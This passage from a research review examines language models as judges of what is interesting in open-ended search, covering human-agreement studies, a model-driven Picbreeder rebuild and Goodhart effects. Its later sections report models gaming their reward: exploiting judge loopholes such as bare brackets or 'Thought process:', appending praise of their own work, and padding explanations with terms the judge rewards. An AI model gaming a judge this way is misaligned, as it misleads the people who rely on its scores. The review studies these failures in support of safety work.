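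Two further tests are closer to what a search has to do. In the first, a language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions, and Gangloff kept those that an automated prover could prove. The judge then had to pick out the real theorem from a group of usually six. It ranked the real one first in 34 per cent of groups, against 21 per cent for a random choice. Once Gangloff removed the measurements that depend on the surrounding text, which leads up to the real theorem and so gives it away, the remaining ones did no better. Zhang and colleagues brought in a language model to tell worthwhile finds from their trivial variations, and the judge in this test was not very good at doing that in mathematics.

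The second test concerns definitions, a kind of stepping stone that matters mostly for the theorems it makes possible. The judge identified the definitions that contributors had marked as important with an AUROC of only 0.549. A definition's use in later results was a better predictor, at 0.677, although use added nothing for theorems. A judge that looks only at a definition's form has little evidence of its importance.

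The study used open models from 2024 as judges, so current models may do better. However, other studies suggest that more capable models don't always match people more closely.

### What people say when asked

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from people and language models. In the study, 63 people recruited online rated school competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty, and twelve language models rated the same problems 20 times each. Each model's average ratings accounted for between 48 and 78 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings across problems. When the researchers split the people into two halves, one half's averages accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the other's. So the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as another group of people would. The study used only 18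 problems, and one of them was "What is 28 + 13?", which may have made agreement easier.

A model can match people's average rating without matching any individual's rating. Suppose half of a group rates a problem 20 and the other half rates it 80. A model that always answers 50 matches the average but is 30 points away from every person. Mishra and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch as the average distance ratings would have to move to turn the model's distribution of answers into the human one. By this measure, two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. Mistral 7B, a small model, was 12.4 points from the human ratings, while the far more capable GPT-5 and o3 were 21.2 and 21.9 points away.

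Pooling answers from different models brought them closer to the human ratings. A pool of three Mistral models and o3 came within 9.1 points, whereas GPT-5 and o3 together were still 20.6 points away. A varied set of models can therefore reproduce the disagreement among people, but adding a second model of a similar kind may help very little.

The models also seemed to have different reasons than people for rating a problem as interesting. Among people, ratings of difficulty accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the same person's ratings of interest. For the reasoning models, the figure was 90 per cent or more. Some of the gap may arise because a person's single ratings are noisier than a model's averages. A search that used one of these models to select interesting problems would mostly select hard ones.

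Mishra and colleagues also had people rate problems that models had written. No model's ratings clearly correlated with the human ratings, and the highest correlation, 0.34, could be due to chance. Models that had matched people well on human-written problems did no better than the others. This result matters more for open-ended search than the one on human-written problems, because the judge in such a search mostly rates another model's output.

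Experts on geometry gave a wider range of reasons. Gangloff reports that Quaresma and Graziani's survey, *Towards a structural analysis of interesting geometric theorems* (2026), identified six: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, beauty, and historical or teaching value. Depth and surprise roughly correspond to some of Gangloff's measurements. The match for simplicity is less clear, since listed and named theorems tend to have longer statements than others, though a long statement in Lean may express a simple idea. Gangloff did not measure beauty. The reasons people give may differ from what predicts their choices.

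In the largest comparison, described in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) had GPT-4 write proposals for research collaborations between groups of the Max Planck Society. The leaders of 110 groups rated 4,451 of the proposals from 1 to 5. The most common rating was 1, and about a quarter of the proposals received a 4 or 5.

Gu and Krenn then had other models compare the ideas in pairs, with the titles of the rater's recent papers as context. GPT-4o ranked a highly rated idea above a lower-rated one 67.4 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. A small neural network trained on the leaders' ratings reached 63.2 per cent without the text of the ideas, using only facts about the concepts each idea combined, such as how often papers mention them together. But the network did better than GPT-4o at the top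 of the ranking, where 49 per cent of its first five choices had high ratings, compared with 46 per cent of GPT-4o's.

Only one person rated each idea, so nobody knows how well one group leader could predict another's interest, or how close GPT-4o came to the best possible score.

### Current models and their agreement with one another

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Each question describes a machine-learning project and its results and offers two possible next steps. The project's authors recommended one, and the other comes from a similar paper. The models answered 80 such questions, each with the two steps in both orders.

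The models chose the authors' direction in both orders of presentation for 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of pairs, depending on the model, where random choice would give 25 per cent. They chose the other direction both times for 15.0 to 36.2 per cent. For the remaining pairs, their answers changed with the order.

Ten people answered questions about 23 of the pairs and agreed with the authors 61 per cent of the time. Trehan and Chopra don't compare them directly with the models because the people saw each pair in only one order. We can still make a rough comparison by counting each of a model's answers separately, since a model whose answer changes with the order agrees with the authors in exactly one of two attempts. Counted this way, each model agreed with the authors in between 54 and 76 per cent of its answers. The people fall within that range, so a model's disagreement with the authors is little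 evidence that its taste differs from people's.

Agreeing with the authors isn't clear evidence of human taste either. A rule that always picked the option closer in content to the project description would have matched the authors on 80 per cent of pairs, more than any model did. Choosing between two finished suggestions is also easier than thinking of one. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found that proposals from six recent models matched the ideas in later human papers only 18 per cent as well as those papers matched one another.

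In Trehan and Chopra's study, two models had the same outcome on 61.9 per cent of pairs on average, meaning that both sided with the authors, both sided against them or both gave inconsistent answers. Gangloff found much closer agreement between Qwen and a larger Llama model, whose ratings of theorems had a rank correlation of 0.895. This is probably because most theorems in a library are routine, which two models can easily agree on, whereas both options in each of Trehan and Chopra's pairs are plausible.

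Even so, on 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently chose the direction that the authors had not recommended. The models often chose testing a method at a larger scale or in more settings over applying it to something new or changing it. If models share such biases, using one to propose ideas and another to judge them will not remove them.

### Whose standard a model reflects

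Whether a model matches human interest also depends on which people it is compared with. Gu and Krenn's group leaders gave lower ratings to ideas further from their own research, and Gangloff's design could not detect this kind of personal preference. The leaders also gave slightly lower ratings to ideas built from concepts that a program predicted would be highly cited (2.35 on average, against 2.45 for random concepts). That difference could be due to chance, but several properties of a concept, such as how often it had already been cited, were associated with both higher predicted citations and lower interest.

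A judge of research ideas can therefore reflect one group's taste accurately and misrepresent another's. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge trained on citations, which record the combined response of a research community. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate judge on each researcher's own ratings. Both kinds of judge could reasonably be said to have learned human taste, but they could send a search in different directions.

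OMNI's model of interestingness had no such training, so its answers could reflect either a view about what people find interesting or a preference of its own. Trehan and Chopra ran a relevant test on the 169 cases in which a model had consistently disagreed with the original researchers' choice of direction. Instead of asking which direction the project should pursue, they asked which one the researchers would be more likely to choose. The models gave the same answer as before in most of these cases, so they were wrong about the researchers and not merely expressing a different preference.

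GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were more likely to switch to the authors' side under this wording than under the other prompt changes Trehan and Chopra tried. When they switched, the direction they recommended differed from the one they predicted the researchers would take. A designer who wants a search to follow particular people's interests would do better to name those people in the prompt and check a sample of the answers with them than to ask a model what is interesting.

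## When models do the choosing, does the search go where people's searches go?

A model can agree with people about most single items and still lead a long search somewhere people wouldn't, because each choice changes the options for the next one. Suppose a collection is half faces and half abstract patterns, and a model slightly prefers to breed from faces, with odds of 55 to 45. If the offspring replace the old stock each round, the odds multiply, so there are about seven faces for every pattern after ten rounds and about 55 after twenty. Such a slight preference would hardly show up in a test of single judgements.

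Finding out where a model's choices lead requires running the whole search. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026) did this with Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures for fun. They rebuilt its software and replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

### Picbreeder without visitors

Random mutation alters the pictures in this experiment, as on the original site, so a model influences the search only by choosing among them.

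A session begins with 100 pictures from the archive: 20 each of the top-rated, the best recent, the most branched and the latest, and 20 at random. The model branches from one of them or starts from random networks. It then sees 15 pictures at a time and picks one or more as parents. It can also change the strength of mutation or switch between colour and greyscale. At the 20th generation it must publish one picture. Ten agents work in parallel on a shared archive, and fresh copies of the model rate the pictures from 1 to 5.

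Most runs used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and lasted 2,000 sessions, producing 2,000 pictures. Earle and colleagues ran each version six times. They compared these runs with the complete family trees of 9,758 pictures that people had published on the original site. A model-driven run of that size costs about $10,000 when the agents remember their whole session.

Each session is fixed at 20 generations because agents that could choose when to publish did so almost at once, often publishing several near-copies of the same picture. Twenty is close to the average for people, but people's sessions varied widely, with a median of 11 generations and a maximum of 765.

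Earle and colleagues describe the search as having no explicit global objective, but the agents' instructions include the sentence "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects." Picbreeder's visitors could choose other goals, and one of the most prolific concentrated on plain shapes and straight lines.

### What the four measures capture

Semantic recall measures how well an archive covers a list of 1,824 nouns for things a picture can show. A neural network places words and pictures in the same space, and the program finds the most similar picture in the archive for each noun. The appendix describes the score as an average of these similarities. The main text describes a sum of distances, but higher scores are better, which fits the appendix's description. An archive scores well if it has pictures resembling many of the listed things, such as a teapot or a dog,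 so a beautiful picture that resembles none of them adds little.

Visual coverage measures how spread out the pictures in the archive are. The program picks 100 pictures, each as far as possible from those already picked, then finds the largest distance from any picture in the archive to the nearest of the 100. If that distance is 0.6, the archive contains at least 101 pictures that are all at least 0.6 apart. The other 1,899 could be copies of one another without changing the score, and the 101 don't have to depict anything.

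For semantic coverage, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for each picture, and the program applies the same procedure to the captions. The resulting score should ignore differences that don't affect what a picture shows, but it still rises if Gemini describes similar patches of noise as different objects.

The fourth measure, tree balance, describes the family tree of the published pictures. It is high when each ancestor's descendants divide evenly among its branches, and low when most later pictures descend from a few favourites.

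The table gives averages over the six runs. In the default version, an agent has a memory of only the previous step and no assigned personality.

| Who chooses | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
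| 25% of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| 75% of selections random | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.303 |
| All selections random, model still branches and rates | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of 2 steps | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.339 |
| Memory of 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Memory of whole session, plus request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
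| 10 personas | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personas | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

The default agents' visual coverage (0.614) is practically the same as that of random choice (0.612), but the archives look different. Random choice produces varied pictures, most of which don't resemble anything. The default agents produce recognizable things and then repeat them, and some of their archives contain dozens of slight variations on a fox-like shape or a fishbone.

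On a scale where random choice is 0 per cent and people are 100, the default agents score about 78 per cent on semantic recall, or (0.087 − 0.080)/(0.089 − 0.080), compared with 11 per cent on semantic coverage and 3 per cent on visual coverage. These percentages are rough because the scores are rounded and the human archive comes from a single, unrepeated run. But the agents clearly did much better at the one thing their instructions asked for than at variety.

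Tree balance is better judged by how close it is to the human score of 0.363 than by how high it is, because random choice scores highest. If every picture is equally likely to have offspring, the tree comes out balanced without any skill in choosing. People had favourites, so their tree is less balanced than the random one. The default agents score below the human figure because they kept returning to the same few pictures, and the versions with 100 or more personas score above it.

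### Adding randomness, memory and personas

Earle and colleagues suspected that people choose more on a whim than models do, so they replaced some of the model's selections in each session with random ones. When a quarter of the selections were random, both kinds of coverage rose and recall did not fall. When more were random, the pictures became less legible.

When every selection within a session was random, the model still decided which picture to branch from. Recall was slightly higher than when all choices were random, and a few recognizable forms appeared, so branching and rating alone can steer the search a little. Tree balance was 0.275, about half the value when all choices were random. The agents' habit of returning to favourites therefore appears in their choice of starting picture, and random selections later in the session hardly affect it.

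Visual coverage did not rise steadily with memory. Agents that saw only the current pictures often published duplicates, and their visual coverage was far below that of random choice. Remembering one step helped a great deal, but remembering ten produced the lowest visual coverage in the table. Several of those archives filled with nearly photographic soda cans seen from above, which were almost absent from the other runs. Agents that remembered the whole session did better than those that remembered ten steps, but they also had an extra instruction to explain how their picture differed from earlier ones and to publish nothing redundant, which may explain the improvement.

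The personas are one-line descriptions written by Gemini 3 Pro, such as a preference for images that evoke the smell of campfire smoke. Each session used one chosen at random. Using ten personas did not help, apparently because each stayed in its own part of the archive. One persona sought the dry red of terracotta clay and published many almost identical red squares.

With 100 personas, recall matched the human figure and visual coverage closed about two thirds of the gap between random choice and people. Earle and colleagues think larger casts help because an agent seldom finds pictures of its own kind among the 100 on offer and has to start from someone else's. With 1,000 personas, semantic coverage exceeded that of the human archive. But 10 to 20 per cent of the pictures in those archives are fine-grained, mostly grey patterns that nobody can identify. They suspect that these patterns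 work like adversarial images, which lead a model to see things that people don't. Since a model also wrote the captions, semantic coverage is the least trustworthy of the scores that reached the human level.

The newer Gemini 3 Pro had lower recall than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms. Smaller models drifted towards noise, and two open Qwen models ended up producing only noise. Still, a run with the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced a crude likeness of the skull that Woolley and Stanley had thought virtually impossible to evolve again. A likeness is an easier target than the same picture, but the result shows that a search can get close to that picture without people.

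### Two routes to a car

Earle and colleagues compare two lineages that end in similar pictures of a car. In the human lineage, the published ancestors look like a face, an eye and a frog. In the model-driven one, they look like an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, so the search had reached car parts three publications before the car. The human lineage is a good example of stepping stones because nobody could have predicted the car from the frog.

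The agents did not see the titles earlier agents had given their pictures, so a word such as "dashboard" can't have kept them on the subject. They must have recognized the theme in the pictures or reached it by chance.

This is only one pair of lineages, chosen because their endings match. Both lineages show only published pictures, and each model-driven step covers 20 generations, whereas a human step could cover hundreds. The human steps may look larger partly because some of them took more generations. A fair comparison would measure the change per generation over many lineages.

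### A world where models write for one another

In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, language-model agents leave texts for one another, so they can pass on explanations, which Picbreeder's visitors couldn't do with their pictures. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. They use up energy, find food, talk to neighbours and can have offspring that inherit a slightly altered personality. An agent lives for at most 100 time steps, but its texts can outlast it, and others can read, edit, carry or destroy them. Under the standard prompt, agents have no set goal and may choose their own.

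All the agents used a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. The researchers ran each of eight versions of the world five times, stopping after 3,000 steps or when the population died out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared every new text with all earlier ones in its run and scored its novelty from 0 to 5. A smaller Claude model traced which earlier texts each new one drew on. Neither Claude model influenced the agents, unlike the judge in OMNI-EPIC, so the agents could not adapt to the scores.

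| Version | Average length of run | Texts per agent | Texts scoring above 4.2 | Longest line of descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 steps | 5.31 | 0.21% | 175 |
| Memory of 20 steps instead of 1 | 755 steps | 2.84 | not stated | 200 |
| No encouragement to explore or choose goals | 1,590 steps | 2.33 | not stated | 152 |
| Prompt urging creativity | 108 steps | 9.62 | 0.19% | not stated |
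| Agents cannot read texts | 2,251 steps | 3.29 | 0.12% | 51 |
| Plentiful food, memory of 20 steps | 419 steps | 3.70 | 1.06% | 102 |

Most texts repeated something and scored zero in every version, but the subject matter changed over time. The agents began with greetings and lists of where to find food, and later wrote plans, rotas and a "collaboration wiki". In one run, after about 2,600 steps, they wrote orders for everyone to report to a command hub, calls for freedom, and a further order threatening to destroy unauthorized collaborations.

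A prompt that urged agents to be creative led them to write a lot and neglect eating and reproducing, and the population soon died out. The share of highly novel texts was no larger than with the standard prompt.

Novelty scores are hard to compare between runs of different lengths. A new text late in a long run has to differ from far more earlier texts, so the share of novel texts should fall as the archive grows. The first text in one run read "Hello, I'm alive!" and scored 5, presumably because nothing came before it. The plentiful-food runs may have a higher share of novel texts partly because they were short.

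*TerraLingua* treats novelty alone as insufficient and also looks for long lines of descent, in which agents keep extending earlier work. In the control version, where agents couldn't read each other's texts, the longest lines still averaged 51 texts. Some of that descent may have passed through messages and agents' own memories, and some may be similarity that the tracing model misclassified as influence. The lines of 175 texts in the runs with readable texts are much longer, even though those runs were shorter, so being able to read the texts probably did matter. But *TerraLingua* has no human comparison on the same grid, so it can't show whether people's searches would have gone the same way.

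### Repetition in other long runs

In the rebuilt Picbreeder, chance makes the variations and a model chooses among them. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied a language model that makes the variations, with no selection among them. The model rewrote a small program 300 times in a row, and they accepted every valid rewrite. The programs steer an agent around a grid. The researchers counted distinct programs and distinct structures, treating two programs as having the same structure if they differed only in details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

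Across 150 chains run with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction, the median chain visited about 10 structures. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Ordinary random mutation, starting from the same programs, visited about 143 structures.

The prompt's wording made a large difference. Asking for "a small mutation" led to an average of 1.7 structures, while asking for "exploratory modifications" led to 140, about as many as random mutation. The choice of model mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as six programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 225 structures. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt in that comparison, but it shows that a model doesn't have to keep returning to the same programs.

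Loops can also narrow when no one asks the models to change anything. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had one model draw a picture from a text, another describe the picture, the first draw the description, and so on for 100 rounds. They used novelty search to find 100 very different starting texts and ran each at seven levels of randomness. The 700 loops ended in about 12 kinds of scene, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms. The exact number depends on the clustering method, which gave 14 to 20 kinds when applied to each level of randomness separately.

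How much the content shifted from step to step depended on the describing model and hardly at all on the image generator. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze attributes the endpoints largely to the training images, which show what people tend to photograph. In that sense endpoints such as the lighthouse come from people, although few people would choose to end a 100-round search there. Hintze and colleagues also note that stories and drawings passed along a chain of people drift towards what those people find familiar.

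Conversations between models often get stuck too. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), 35 of 50 opening sentences led two models to repeat each other within 25 turns.

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small Qwen model access to files and let it set its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several checkers for perfect and square numbers, all common exercises in training data. It also repeated tasks because it had not recorded them. Saving each task with its action and outcome gave the most varied results.

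Different models repeat different things. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that agents without a task behave in patterns specific to their model instead of exploring at random. Gemini 3 Pro's recurring mushrooms fit this finding. If the outcome depends on which model chooses, the model at least partly determines what the search targets, even if every model learned from people.

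### Taste, eyesight, boldness or the set-up

Poor taste in models could explain the Picbreeder result. The recall scores are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, since the default agents found recognizable objects nearly as well as people did. But recall measures what the agents had been told to look for. Nobody asked people to rate the models' pictures alongside the human ones, and Earle and colleagues rely on their own impression that the human archive is more evocative. Models may also judge finished pictures well but be bad at spotting a dull picture with promise.

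Poor perception explains some of the failures. Agents overloaded with images sometimes mixed up their positions or misdescribed them, and the smaller models ended up with noise. Poor perception explains the soda cans less well, because a model has to see well to breed a nearly photographic can by choosing among mutants. Gurkan and colleagues' models also narrowed their search when they had only short programs to look at.

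Earle and colleagues lean towards a lack of boldness as the explanation. Random selections are a crude substitute for boldness, and a quarter of them improved variety without harming recall. *OdysseyArena* (2026) also supports this explanation. It tests agents on long tasks with definite solutions, where taste matters little. Of 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro, 38 involved settling on a poor strategy without exploring enough. Memory problems appeared in 27 and repeated invalid actions in 13, with some runs counted more than once. Small open models explore even less. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), two Qwen models exploring without a task reached an average of only 22 and 28 per cent of the checkpoints, often because they looped or stopped early.

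How boldly a model searches seems to depend partly on its instructions and training. When Gurkan and colleagues asked for exploratory changes, their chains became about as varied as those produced by random mutation. Nachkov and colleagues expect that models could learn to choose varied tasks if trained to.

The set-up is the hardest explanation to rule out. The original site had many different users, whereas the default version uses the same model for every agent. The gains from 100 personas suggest that much of the missing variety came from differences among the users. Mixing models was not enough, since runs that randomly assigned each agent one of several Gemini models had lower recall than runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

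The sentence about familiar objects may matter just as much. An agent that follows it has a reason to pass over a picture that doesn't look like anything yet, which is the problem Lehman and Stanley saw with objectives. Earle and colleagues varied noise, memory and personas but kept that sentence throughout. Removing it would be an easy test, and if the archives then became more diverse, the instruction would be part of the reason they had lacked diversity.

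Having people use the rebuilt system, with the same instruction and 20-generation sessions, would test the effect of the rest of the set-up. In another version, people could choose only which picture to branch from, and the model would make the other choices. If the family tree then looked like the original site's and the pictures became more varied, the models' tendency to keep choosing the same pictures would account for much of the difference.

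## Does the standard of interest survive being searched against?

A judge that agrees with people on an ordinary sample of finds can still mislead a search, because a search does not keep an ordinary sample. It keeps the candidates with the highest ratings, and a candidate can get a high rating either by being good or by setting off one of the judge's mistakes. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which *OMNI* quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". ("Target" here just means a score that someone is trying to raise.)

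Suppose a model rates stories sensibly, except that one story in 10,000 is dull but contains an odd phrase that earns it a perfect score, which no other story gets. A batch of 10 stories has a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a story, so a small test would make the model look reliable. The chance rises to 63 per cent in a batch of 10,000, and a search that keeps the best-rated story will then keep the dull one. In MAP-Elites, that story would hold its cell permanently, since nothing can beat a perfect score, and it would become a parent of more stories with the same phrase.

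### Failures of hand-written measures

Formulas for novelty and curiosity had this problem before researchers used language models as judges. They rewarded robots for stopping at new spots on the empty floor outside a maze that wasn't fully enclosed, agents for watching television static, and swarms for aimless motion that was new only as measured by an image embedding. The programs followed their formulas correctly, but the formulas measured something that often accompanies interest, and the searches found cases where it was present without anything interesting.

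A novelty formula scores a trick lower each time it is repeated, so the search has to vary the trick to keep scoring well. This leads to the endless trivial variations that Zhang and colleagues complain about. But a model that rates quality without seeing the archive will give the same story the same rating the thousandth time, so a search can keep repeating a single successful trick.

### Ratings between 0.995 and 1

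The story and opinion searches in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* show signs of this. Six people rated texts from the searches, giving 280 ratings in total, two per text. They generally gave higher ratings to texts that the language model had also rated higher for quality, but among texts the model rated from 0.995 to 1, its ratings were no longer related to theirs. The researchers suspect that the searches had found wording that the model rated highly but people didn't like.

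Exploitation may not be the whole explanation, because differences within such a narrow range could be mostly noise. Noise would still be a problem for the search. The researchers had chosen the ranges to hold similar numbers of texts, which means that many texts scored in the top 0.005 of the scale. When two of these competed for a cell, the program chose between them based on a difference that meant nothing to readers.

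The opinion search did worse when the researchers replaced the language model's ratings with a cruder score, based on how close each text's embedding was to that of the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts were very similar to that phrase. The table gives people's average ratings out of 5.

| How the search began and varied its texts | Embedding as judge | Language model as judge |
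|---|---|---|
| No hand-written examples, standard variation | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Hand-written examples, standard variation | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| No hand-written examples, gradual replacement of examples in the prompt | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Hand-written examples, gradual replacement | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Each figure rests on only five texts, but the language model did better in every row.

### Weak and strong pressure

OMNI puts little optimization pressure on the language model that judges which tasks are interesting. The model sorts a list of tasks, and no part of the system learns to write tasks that the model will rate as interesting. Zhang and colleagues think that if a task generator were trained to do this, the model might eventually stop being a good indicator of what is interesting.

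If a judge accepts a share *a* of all proposals, filtering can multiply the frequency of any one kind of proposal by at most 1/*a*. In the OMNI-EPIC run where GPT-4o accepted 22 of 23 tasks, the check could have made tasks it wrongly accepts at most 23/22 times as common, an increase of under 5 per cent. Picking the best of *n* candidates can multiply the frequency by at most *n*.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a related limit on how far picking the best of *n* outputs can shift the distribution of outputs. The limit is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, or 1.7 bits for the best of 8 and 6.2 bits for the best of 200.

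These limits apply to a single round. The effect compounds when the winners become parents. If the odds of a faulty kind of story double each round, that kind grows from one story in 10,000 to more than half of all stories in 14 rounds. Training the generator on the judge's verdicts can have an even larger effect, because outputs that the generator had almost never produced can become common.

More search pressure isn't always worse, as Wahi points out. A judge that rates everything one point too high does no harm, because the ranking stays right. Even light pressure can do harm if the judge's mistake lies close to what the generator already does. In Wahi's example, an automatic search that revised only a prompt raised the share of explanations that a model judge passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an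 Oracle* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, in which the revised prompt added a stock preamble full of terms the judge rewarded to every explanation.

### Which mistakes a generator finds

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's mistakes a model in training would exploit. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another model's verdict as the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that is only an opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues listed 14 patterns like these and measured how often the untrained model produced each one and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the 256 answers in each training step gives a pattern's "exposure", the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

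If a pattern makes up 1 per cent of answers and the judge accepts it 75 per cent of the time, its exposure is 0.01 × 0.75 × 256 = 1.92. In the main experiments, no pattern below that value took hold within 300 steps. The model exploited the judge in 12 runs of these experiments, and each time it began with the pattern of highest exposure. That was also the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the 12. So a judge's worst mistake may stay harmless for a long time if the model rarely triggers it.

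Of two related judges, the one with higher accuracy in ordinary tests (0.979 against 0.933) was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the other was exploited in only one. The comparisons with mathematicians and survey participants are also ordinary tests, so even excellent agreement with people wouldn't show that a judge can withstand a search.

There are two reasons not to apply these numbers directly to novelty. The judges had a reference answer to compare with, which no judge of interest has. Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the patterns in the model beforehand. Without planting, the model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers and exploited nothing within 300 steps. A search that rewards unusual outputs might produce such patterns unprompted, but Lyu and colleagues did not test such a search.

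Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where real successes were so rare that a false one stood out. The same may happen at the edge of an open-ended search, where a false success can easily take a cell that has no good occupant. In six runs, a second pattern of exploitation took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. A long search may therefore begin with the mistakes that are easiest to find and later exploit those the judge makes most reliably.

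### Training on judgments of writing, ideas and problems

Creative writing has no reference answer either. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that a model trained on the scores of an ordinary reward model learned to append explanations and praise of its own work. These made up about 22 per cent of its average response, compared with 10 per cent for a model trained only on examples and under 5 per cent for a model trained with a different kind of judge.

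The failure in *TIGER*, which generates research ideas, was subtler. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small generator using a learned model of the preferences of GPT-5.6 Terra, a larger model. The full method also subtracted points for faults such as repackaged literature and invented research gaps. A generator trained without those penalties was still rewarded for matching Terra's predicted preferences, but Terra itself preferred the full method's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons.

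With the penalties in place, strong pressure worked better than weak pressure. Terra preferred the trained generator's ideas to the best of eight from the untrained one, as chosen by the same copy of its taste, in 60 of 76 comparisons. Two doctoral students preferred ideas from generators trained on their own ratings to GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, which could be due to chance. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* also reports success from training on the verdicts of a judge that had learned from citations, but the ideas were only judged to have higher potential, which does not establish that they would earn citations.

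Pressure for novelty can also lower other qualities even when no evaluator is fooled. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites an experiment in which quadrupling the weight on novelty raised the novelty score of research ideas from 6.4 to 7.3 and lowered their feasibility from 6.1 to 4.9.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied systems where one model writes mathematical problems and another learns to solve them. They argue that over long runs the problem-writer learns to exploit its reward and produces artificially complicated problems that teach the solver nothing. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe the same tendency towards complex theorems of no fundamental importance. This is a concern for any search that uses Gangloff's measurements, because a generator can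 produce long proofs and many layers of earlier results without finding anything a mathematician would want.

### Asking people again

Zhang and colleagues propose correcting the model of interestingness with new human ratings as often as necessary. People would rate finds that the model has recently approved, and the researchers would retrain the model on those ratings. This addresses the problem directly, since people would see the finds that the model misjudges.

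However, each correction covers only the mistakes that people have noticed. Lyu and colleagues imitated such a correction in four runs by blocking one pattern with a fixed rule, and in each run the model exploited a different pattern. A small set of human ratings may also make a judge seem more reliable than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned on 15 software directories agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on those directories, but 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54 repositories.

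*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) improves the judge's prompt automatically by training a generator and a detector against each other. This saves human effort, but it can't correct a mistake that both share.

### Several judges, or several questions

Bradley and colleagues suggest using several models, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. If each of three judges wrongly accepts a given kind of fake one time in 100, and their errors are independent, all three accept it one time in a million. But if the same phrase causes all three to make this error, the rate stays at one in 100. The two models that rated Gangloff's theorems were far from independent.

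Asking a model different questions may help more than asking different models. In *TIGER*, the copy of Terra's taste and the penalties that made such a difference both used the same base model, Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers also had Qwen rewrite every idea in neutral language before scoring, so that confident wording wouldn't raise the score. Terra preferred the results with rewriting in 45 of 76 comparisons, a margin that could be due to chance. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) tested model judges on 150 examples where length, formatting or tone might mislead them. Giving the judges explicit criteria made every one more robust.

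Bailey and colleagues use one model as problem-writer, solver and guide. The guide scores each new problem for how natural it is and how relevant it is to a set of unsolved problems. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. But the guide needs a set of unsolved problems, which a search without a goal doesn't have.

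### Comparing finds with the archive

A judge that sees earlier finds can reject repeated tricks. The problem-writer in *CompassPlay* (2026) learned to copy the example problems in its prompt because copies earned a good reward. Weighting the reward by novelty reduced the copying, and the system then solved as many problems in total as a simpler method, using 40 per cent less computing time. Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity for the same purpose.

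This remedy brings back the weakness of hand-written novelty measures, because a slightly altered trick may pass as new. Using a language model for the comparison only partly solves this. In OMNI-EPIC, GPT-4o made such comparisons and still accepted many near-identical errands.

### Checks outside the judge

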